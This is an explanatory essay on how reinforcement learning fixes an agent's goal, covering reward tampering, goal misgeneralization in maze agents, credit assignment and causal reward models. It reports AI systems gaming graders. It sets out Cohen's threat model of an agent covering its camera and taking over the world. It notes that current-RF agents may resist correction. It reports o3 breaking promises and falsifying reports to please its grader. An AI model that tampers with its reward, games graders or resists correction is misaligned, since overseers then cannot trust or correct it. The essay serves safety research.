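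Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might reward each short success. Because a cured patient no longer needs therapy and so provides no more reward, the AI might keep the patient practising for one minute at a time, even if it understood the disorder correctly.

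Rewarding progress does not always make an agent treat a means as an end. A method from 1999 rewards an agent for moving to a state of higher value and penalizes it for moving to one of lower value. In the three-state example, the agent would receive 18.6 for reaching the means, another 1.2 for reaching the end and a penalty of 19.8 for returning to the common state, so these amounts cancel out over a full cycle. Staying at the means would bring no further reward, and the agent would still lose 1 per step there, so it would do better to move on.

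Another approach scores each action by how much worse it is than the best action available in the same state. Work from 2024 found that exact scores preserve the optimal policies, but that agents trained on approximate scores did poorly on a range of tasks.

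## When the reward signal is itself the candidate goal

The agent that collected keys pursued an upstream proxy, but an agent could instead pursue a downstream one, such as the sensor's signal or the reward itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may come to pursue the signal because it investigates the source of its reward and identifies it correctly.

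### A box that reports how good the world is

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and passes it to the agent as a reward:

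state of the world → number on the box → camera image → number the program reads → reward

The agent has no model of the world at first, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward. Cohen considers two models the agent could form. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent.

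If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, these numbers have always been the same, and both models fit every past reward. Both also name real causes, since changing either number would have changed the reward. An agent that compares the models by Bayes' rule multiplies its initial odds by how much better one model predicted the data:

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = [P(proximal) / P(distal)] × [P(data | proximal) / P(data | distal)]

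The last ratio is 1, so ordinary experience leaves the odds where they started.

The agent could test the two models by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera records the number on the paper, the reward is 1, and the agent rejects the distal model.

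This is the same kind of test that exposed the lamp in the chest rooms. It correctly identifies what produces the reward, but the designers meant the reward as information about something else. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased the designers, and Cohen and colleagues find that no observation can refute that conclusion.

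The designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to signal that the resulting reward doesn't count. But the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward equals the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks adding such complications might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to find out whether this could work.

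### What the argument assumes

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen lists six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
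5. If an agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, some way of taking over the world probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two lead from there to a catastrophe. People would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so an agent that planned far ahead would first make sure that nobody could stop it. It would then keep using resources, including those people need to grow food, to make its reward slightly more secure. An agent could fail to take over the world and still have the wrong goal, so only the first four assumptions matter for whether causal knowledge settles the goal.

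A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent can earn 0.6 per step by improving the world, and it plans over N steps. Testing the models takes one step. If the distal model is right, the agent earns nothing in that step and then goes back to work. If the proximal model is right, the agent earns 1 in that step and in every later one by keeping the paper in place. With a probability p that the proximal model is right, and ignoring the risk of being switched off, the expected gain from testing is

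0.4Np − 0.6(1 − p)

The test is worthwhile for an agent that plans over 1,000 steps if p is above about 0.15%, but for an agent that plans over five steps, p has to be above 23%. This is why Cohen thinks short-sighted agents might avoid the problem. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

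Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for an agent that has only ever played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game. But an agent that works with cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so a hypothesis about the camera adds little complexity. For that agent, better knowledge of the world makes the unintended goal easier to represent.

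The argument depends on the first assumption more than it appears to. An agent could understand exactly where its reward comes from without using that understanding to decide what to pursue. Cohen's agent does use it because, like the planning agent with two learned models, it chooses the actions that its model of reward predicts will earn the most.

### Two places to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to show where an agent could interfere between an outcome and its reward. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind:

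observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward: R*ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Sₜ is the state of the environment at time t. Θₜ stands for the reward function that is actually running, usually a program on a computer, and Θ* stands for the one the designers intended. An agent's action can affect the next state, but it may also affect the next reward function. The diagram then contains two paths to reward:

action → state → observed reward

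action → reward function → observed reward

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Such a goal requires a path of arrows in the causal diagram from a decision through the event to a reward. The path does not guarantee the goal, since the agent may lack the skill to use it or the reward may not respond to the change.

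The second path allows reward function tampering, in which the agent alters the program or the feedback that trains it. The agent can also leave the program alone and corrupt the information the program receives about the state, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input (reward function input) tampering. For example, the agent could hold paper in front of the camera or trip the sensor in the chest's lid by hand.

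Their running example is a grid with three rocks and a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock there. If the agent could also edit the reward program so that rocks count as +1, it could earn 4 by pushing everything into the goal area, although the intended reward for this would be −2.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a remedy called current-RF optimization, which changes how the agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary agent predicts its reward function at each future time and adds up the rewards it would receive. An agent using current-RF optimization evaluates every predicted state with the reward function it has now. In symbols, R(Sₖ; Θₜ) replaces R(Sₖ; Θₖ), where t is the present and k is a later time.

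In the rocks and diamonds example, this reverses the agent's preference:

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Value by the current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Push only the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the program, then push everything in | 4 | −2 |

The agent still knows that editing the program would bring in more reward. That is no longer a reason to edit it, because the later reward function has no direct effect on the agent's score.

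An agent that uses current-RF optimization may try to prevent its designers from correcting a mistake in its reward function. This can happen if the agent foresees that it will act differently after the correction and judges those future actions by its present function.

The method also does not stop the agent from corrupting the inputs. If the current function gives 1 whenever the chest's sensor is triggered, the agent can still score 1 by triggering the sensor without opening the chest. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate problem that needs its own design principle. One approach is to apply the reward function to the agent's own prediction of whether the chest is open. But the designers would then have to locate "the chest is open" in a model the agent has learned, which is much like building the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues wanted.

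Cohen's agent also has the difficulty of learning the reward function from its rewards. Cohen said in the interview that there was no convincing way to turn a written goal into a program that chooses actions to achieve it. That is less true now that language models carry out written instructions, but they learn to do so partly from reward, so ambiguity about the reward function can return during training.

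### Reinforcement without a desire for reward

Alex Turner gives the main reply in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any concern for reward.

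The training algorithm makes this easier to see. In one of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, the change in the network's parameters θ after an action is

Δθ = αG ∇ log π(a | s)

α is a small step size, and G is the return that followed. The remaining term is the direction that makes the chosen action, a, more likely in situation s. The return determines the size of the update, but the policy does not need to receive it as an input or predict it. If the chest agent always opens chests and never touches the sensor, training strengthens chest-opening, and there is no tampering for it to strengthen.

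The CoinRun agent fits this account because it kept running past the end wall even though its own estimate of future reward had fallen. Its behaviour also shows that Turner's reply offers little reassurance that an agent will pursue the intended goal, since an agent that does not pursue reward may still pursue a corner, a key or some other proxy.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the score from its first attempts at each game to work out what it should be doing. It therefore treats the score it observes as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This is a strong argument that a very adaptable agent will reason about reward, but it does not show that the agent would prefer a forged score to a real one. An agent that uses the score to discover each game's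 objective would play identically to an agent that wants the score itself, until one of them had a chance to forge it.

Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they describe different kinds of agent. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its claims to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which train a policy directly from reward. Cohen describes something closer to a planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post about the dispute, notes that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms have reward as their target.

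### Language models that reason about their graders

Turner's reply is most convincing for agents that start training with no knowledge of reward. A language model's pretraining text already covers reinforcement learning and automated graders, so the model may reason about its own grader early in training, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores. Turner has since accepted this point but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer.

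OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines o3, a 2025 reasoning model, at several points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. It became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. The model also searched its files more often for a grader it assumed was there. In one test, metagaming became more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

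A model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts, and can act on beliefs it never writes down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed a model's beliefs directly and measured how its behaviour changed. They fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about what its grader rewards. They chose fine-tuning over putting the information in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

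Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences in each set of documents, and reversed those preferences for a second copy of the model. Changing only the belief about the grader would have left the result ambiguous, because a model that learns that graders prefer a certain coding style might infer that users like it too.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to complete a coding task. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The two conditions separate four possible goals:

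| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: complete the task | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
| Goal: be honest | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Goal: do what leadership wants | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Goal: do what the grader rewards | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Early o3 version: promises broken | 40% | 24% |
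| Late o3 version: promises broken | 87% | 9% |

The late version comes closest to the pattern for an agent that follows its grader. The early version shows only a weak tendency in that direction. The two versions differed in a similar way in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues also ran tests on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The relative influence of the other three changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

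The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and the method usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for its code. On short Python tasks, this version shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred way of building lists, compared with 33 for the original model. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the average shift only from 2 to 15 points.

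These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a grader's preferences guide a model's behaviour, even against its developers' wishes. They don't show that the reward number is the model's goal. The documents always linked the grader's approval to reward, so the results can't distinguish a goal of approval from a goal of reward. The model might also seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Turner's reward optimizer would have to reliably choose reward over its task, and following a grader's preference about quotation marks does not meet that standard. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks.

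Safety training had mixed effects on o3. In a test where the model could falsify logs, OpenAI found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the late version to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, occurring in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

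The researchers could not yet tell whether the large drop in the log test meant the model had found better reasons to be honest or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Højmark and colleagues review evidence from Anthropic's models that makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using that representation to earn reward.

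## Which goal training selects in a maze study

The same rewards can fit several goals, but a trained agent still behaves in some particular way in each new situation. The proof by Friedl and colleagues assumes that training may produce any agent that earns the maximum reward. If real training nearly always produced agents with the intended goal, the ambiguity would matter little. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* discusses whether training has an implicit Occam's razor that selects simple goals.

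In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated what determines which goal training selects. They trained hundreds of agents in mazes and tested each one on choices it had never faced. An agent's choices were fairly predictable from its training history and from which features its network learned most readily.

### The mazes

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The maze contains a goal object with one of three colors (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), so there are 12 possible goals. The agent sees an image of the maze and moves one cell at a time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −0.1. An episode lasts at most 200 moves.

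Suppose the goal is a red cross. An agent that seeks red things, one that seeks crosses and one that seeks any object will take equally short routes to it. The rewards are the same for all three, however many such mazes the agents solve.

Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each goal, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black goals. The main analysis used these 96 two-stage agents and the original 12, or 108 in all. To develop their predictive method, they trained another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. The mazes for these agents contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

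Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if any, it reached first.

### What the agents pursued

Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

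P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function. This is a demanding assumption. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, for instance, it has to choose A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

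Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agent that had learned to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent that had learned to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

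The red-cross agent misgeneralized if its designers wanted it to seek red things, but not if they wanted it to seek crosses. Its network would have been biased towards crosses either way.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

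Training an agent on one goal could also limit what it learned from a later one. When an agent's goal changed from a red diamond to a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses much less than did an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that already heads for red things will find a red cross without using its shape. The training records support this explanation, because an agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, but in some cases did not drop when the two goals shared a feature.

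### Simulating how a goal forms

Brown and Young call their predictive method latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a few hidden weights and simulates how training would change them:

1. The hidden weights are a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests.
2. A rule turns the weights into choices. A list φ has a one for each feature an object has and a zero for each it lacks, and the object's value is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S represents how readily the network learns each feature and how learning one feature affects the value of another.
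3. The simulation trains the weights on each goal in turn. It takes 100 steps per stage, and the second stage starts with the weights from the end of the first.

In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object. In a training maze with no distractor, the probability of reaching the goal is therefore p = σ(v). Each step of the simulation changes the weights in the direction that most increases

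J = p + τh(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when success and failure are equally likely. This term has weight τ and stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.

The direction of each step is

(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

This is zero when v = 1/τ, so training stops once the goal's value reaches that level. Until then, training raises the values of the goal's features together, and the features the network learns most readily gain the most. If one feature already has a high value, the goal's value starts closer to 1/τ, so the other features gain less. This effect is called blocking, and psychologists have long used a similar model to explain it in animal conditioning.

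The matrix S, the number τ and a common starting value for the weights together contain 57 adjustable numbers. Brown and Young fitted them to the observed choices and used the same numbers for all the agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, so simulated training stops when the goal's value is about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

With these fitted numbers, the simulation gives the following values for three features:

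| Simulated training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

In the last two rows, the values for red and cross add up to about 1.43, so both simulated agents are equally good at reaching a red cross, and a designer who tested them in mazes containing only a red cross would see no difference. They differ when a maze also contains a red diamond. The first agent should reach the cross first 75% of the time and the diamond 7% of the time. The second should reach the diamond first 55% of the time and the cross 36% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only red crosses.

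### How well the predictions work

When Brown and Young fitted the method to all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. This figure fell to 79.0% when they considered only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects.

They also tested the method on training histories it had not been fitted to. In the table, the error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, and zero would be perfect:

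| Method | Held-out histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The most impressive result is in the middle column. A method fitted only to agents with one goal predicted much of what happened when agents learned two goals in succession, with about half the error of assuming that all outcomes were equally likely. Any method that gives each object a single value will make some error. Even fitting separate values to each agent's own choices left an error of 0.092.

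The table also shows that earlier training clearly matters, because predictions based only on the last stage were much worse. The order of the stages matters less, since ignoring it barely increased the error on held-out histories. Brown and Young found strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature, and they suggest that their method may not yet capture these effects fully.

### The part played by chance

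Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that determines a network's initial parameters and other random events in training. Many similar training histories partly make up for this, but they cannot show how often the same history would lead to a different goal with a different seed.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested which goal training selects. They built on Langosco and colleagues' finding that an agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The agent seemed to prefer colour over shape, the opposite of the usual pattern in Brown and Young's mazes.

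Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in a simplified maze, changing only the random seed between them. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The images encode colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green ones, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Agents that happened to rely on the green channel later pursued green lines, which looked like a preference for shape. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

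Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a few agents would probably never see this goal, but could not rule out getting it in the next run.

These results support the objection that something always fixes the goal, but they are not very reassuring. The reward and a correct world model do not settle the goal by themselves, and the network's biases, its earlier training and chance help to determine it. Designers could use a method like Brown and Young's to choose a training history that favours the goal they want. Without one, they would be relying on the network's biases happening to match their intentions.

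### From mazes to large models

The maze results are weak evidence about large models. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Their agents also chose only between visible features of an object, so a bias towards crosses does not show whether training would favour an open chest or the sensor that detects it.

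Network size may matter too. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early training on one kind of data made it harder for language models to learn another kind later, and that the effect was stronger in models with less capacity. The study measured how well the models fitted data and did not examine their goals, but it gives a reason to suspect that small maze networks exaggerate blocking.

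There is some direct evidence that early training has lasting effects on larger models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text. For one model, they added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data. After identical further training, the models answered questions that offered a choice between a good and a bad action. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

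But a third model, trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly, also ended up choosing the bad action less often than the ordinary model. If the effect of those documents had simply persisted, it would have chosen the bad action more often.

The effect was also much weaker in a more capable system. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, on some of the same documents and then taught it to reason about mathematics and code. Good and bad documents still had the expected effects on the multiple-choice questions, though the differences were smaller. In tests of realistic conversations and agentic tasks, the two versions did not differ consistently. The study used about 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the earlier study, so the effect might have lasted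 longer with more of them.

How much later training changes a model may also depend on how strongly the training data favors the change. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the values language models expressed after fine-tuning on example responses mostly survived later training on people's preferences. In common preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values, so training on them put little pressure on the model's values to change. In experiments that widened this difference, preference training could override the earlier values.

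These studies measured tendencies in what models say and choose, which may not be goals that a model would competently pursue. But they suggest that a model's history can matter in ways that ordinary tests miss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared language models that had different data at the end of pretraining but, after fine-tuning, followed instructions, refused requests and performed tasks about equally well. Their behaviour diverged after identical further training.

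## Crediting reward to its causes

In the maze experiments, the goal an agent learned depended partly on chance. One reply is that training could leave less to chance if the agent, or the reward model that trains it, identified what produced each reward and treated that as the goal. Credit assignment methods trace a reward back to the actions that caused it, and causal reward models trace a person's preference back to features of the answer.

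### Which action earned the reward

Suppose an agent can pick up a key at the start of a corridor. It then collects apples for a hundred steps, after which it can use the key, if it has it, to reach a treasure. REINFORCE credits taking the key with the whole return, including the reward from the apples, so the credit varies with how many apples happen to turn up. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aims to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same.

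Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, use a simpler comparison that does not hold outside events fixed. They calculate how much an action a in situation s contributes to a later outcome u:

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a | s) is how often the policy takes the action, and p(a | s, u) is how often it took the action in cases where the outcome followed. If the agent takes the key half the time and gets the treasure only when it has the key, the key's coefficient for the treasure is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. Apples are equally common with and without the key, so the key's coefficient for apples is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The training update multiplies each later reward by its coefficient, so the apples don't affect the credit for the key.

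In a corridor like this one, agents with exact coefficients almost immediately learned to fetch the treasure, while agents trained with REINFORCE did not learn to take the key consistently. When the agents had to estimate the coefficients with a neural network, they still learned faster than agents using rival methods.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) corrects a problem in the method. The method uses coefficients for later rewards but treats the immediate reward as REINFORCE does, so random immediate rewards can obscure the useful signal. The paper reports that extending the coefficients to the immediate reward cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11 in a simple two-action problem. It also reports that standard methods with a learned value estimate remain preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

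Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, try to hold chance events fixed. Their method replays a recorded episode with some actions replaced, and reuses the recorded results wherever the replay matches the original. An action's credit is a weighted average of its effect on the total reward across the possible sets of replacements. In one test, the agent chooses between a branch where its final action determines the reward and a branch where a coin flip does. The method correctly gives the final action no credit on the coin-flip branch. When random noise was added to every reward, the method outperformed ten others on this task.

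Li and colleagues also applied the method to a small grid where the agent has to take a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Taking the key earned no reward itself but received about as much credit as unlocking the door. The credit for other steps depended on the source of the replacement actions. Nearly every step received credit when the actions were random, but the steps after the door received almost none when the actions came from a policy that already headed for the goal while ignoring walls.

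These methods find the actions that led to reward, but they do not determine which result of those actions the agent should value. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their average update is correct for any description of the outcome that captures everything relevant to the reward. In the original chest rooms, where the sensor always works, a designer could describe the outcome as an open chest, a signal from the sensor or a reward of 1, and with exact coefficients the average update would be the same. Li and colleagues similarly prove that their redistributed rewards have the same optimal policies as the original ones, so an agent with the wrong goal that was optimal in training under the original rewards is also optimal under the redistributed ones.

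Better credit assignment could still change which goal training finds. In the keys and chests game, for instance, a less noisy update might sooner reflect the small loss of reward from detours for keys. But this relies on existing differences in reward, so it would not help when two goals earn exactly the same reward.

### Which features earned the preference

Developers often train language models using scores from a learned reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In this setting, crediting reward to its causes means identifying which features of an answer led to its score.

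Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how badly a reward model can fail while predicting preferences well. They used three simulated robot tasks for which they knew the true reward, and generated 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts. They trained reward models on these comparisons, then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

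| Task | Learned reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate of robots trained on the learned reward | Success rate of robots trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward models scored the unsuccessful robots higher than the successful ones, so the robots were competently maximizing the wrong reward. This is misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

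Part of the problem was that the reward model received irrelevant information. In the reaching task, its inputs included the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, which had no effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all of these joint inputs, the robot performed much better. The more of them they left in, the worse it performed.

The feeding robot shows a different problem. The spoon's position relative to the mouth did affect the true reward, which was higher the closer the spoon was to the mouth. But in the recorded attempts the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a low signed difference in position, which kept falling as the spoon moved past the mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. A list of the true causes would not have corrected this mistake, because the spoon's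 position would have been on it.

Causal reward models are meant to prevent such failures. The easiest case for them is a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't affect anyone's preference. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden factor, user engagement, makes answers both better and longer. Length plays the same role here as the lamp in the chest rooms. An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 in predicting preferences, while a causal adjustment correctly gives it a weight of about 0.

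Real raters may prefer an answer because it is long or because it flatters them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its causal diagram with an arrow from the "spurious" feature to the rater's preference. Such a feature does cause the preference, and designers want to remove its influence because they do not think it should. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, explaining that "true" causality refers to what the user believes is true.

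The designers therefore have to name the unwanted feature Z. The ideal is a reward r that would stay the same if Z alone changed:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been if Z had the value z. These altered versions are hard to obtain, so Wang and colleagues instead penalize the reward model during training if the distribution of its rewards varies with Z. This is a weaker requirement than the ideal.

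One test of the method used questions where the user suggests an answer. In 80% of the training pairs, the preferred response began "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% the rejected response did. For 92.67% of the test questions, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model used this phrase in all 50 sampled responses. Applying the penalty across all responses reduced this share to 62.64%, and applying it separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%.

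One likely reason for the difference is that responses with the phrase were more often correct in this data. A perfect reward model would therefore give them higher scores on average, so a penalty across all responses penalizes the model for being accurate. The separate penalty avoids this by comparing preferred responses only with one another. But in a test on film reviews, while the separate penalty reduced a bias linked to mentions of music, accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%.

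In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask designers to specify what should matter instead. They assume the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these attributes for each question and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, because neither is relevant and differences in style should not count.

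This raised one 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also added training examples reached 82.5%. The new method was more accurate on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code.

A successor, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), requires no list of either kind. It splits a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and predicts the reward from the "causal" part alone. Training removes information about preferences from the other part. A limit on how much information the causal part can hold encourages the model to drop anything unnecessary from it. Yang and colleagues report that its rewards depend less on length and flattery,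 and that language models trained on them perform better.

The method can make a reward model depend on fewer accidental features, but it still trains the model to predict the raters' verdict. The causal part is defined as whatever is sufficient to predict human preferences. If a confident tone persuades raters to accept wrong answers, tone helps predict their preferences and so belongs in the causal part.

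### Total and direct effects

Whether a variable counts as a cause of reward depends on which effect an investigator measures. The total effect of X on the reward R is the change in expected reward when someone switches X on and lets everything that follows respond:

total effect = E[R | do(X = 1)] − E[R | do(X = 0)]

The controlled direct effect is the change when someone also holds the other variables, M, at fixed values m:

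controlled direct effect = E[R | do(X = 1, M = m)] − E[R | do(X = 0, M = m)]

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) apply this distinction inside a reward model. They treat an ordinary comparison of two answers as a total effect, because it includes any influence passing through neurons that track style. To measure a direct effect, they find the neurons whose activity is most closely related to five features, such as length and exclamation marks, and hold each neuron's activity at its median when scoring both answers.

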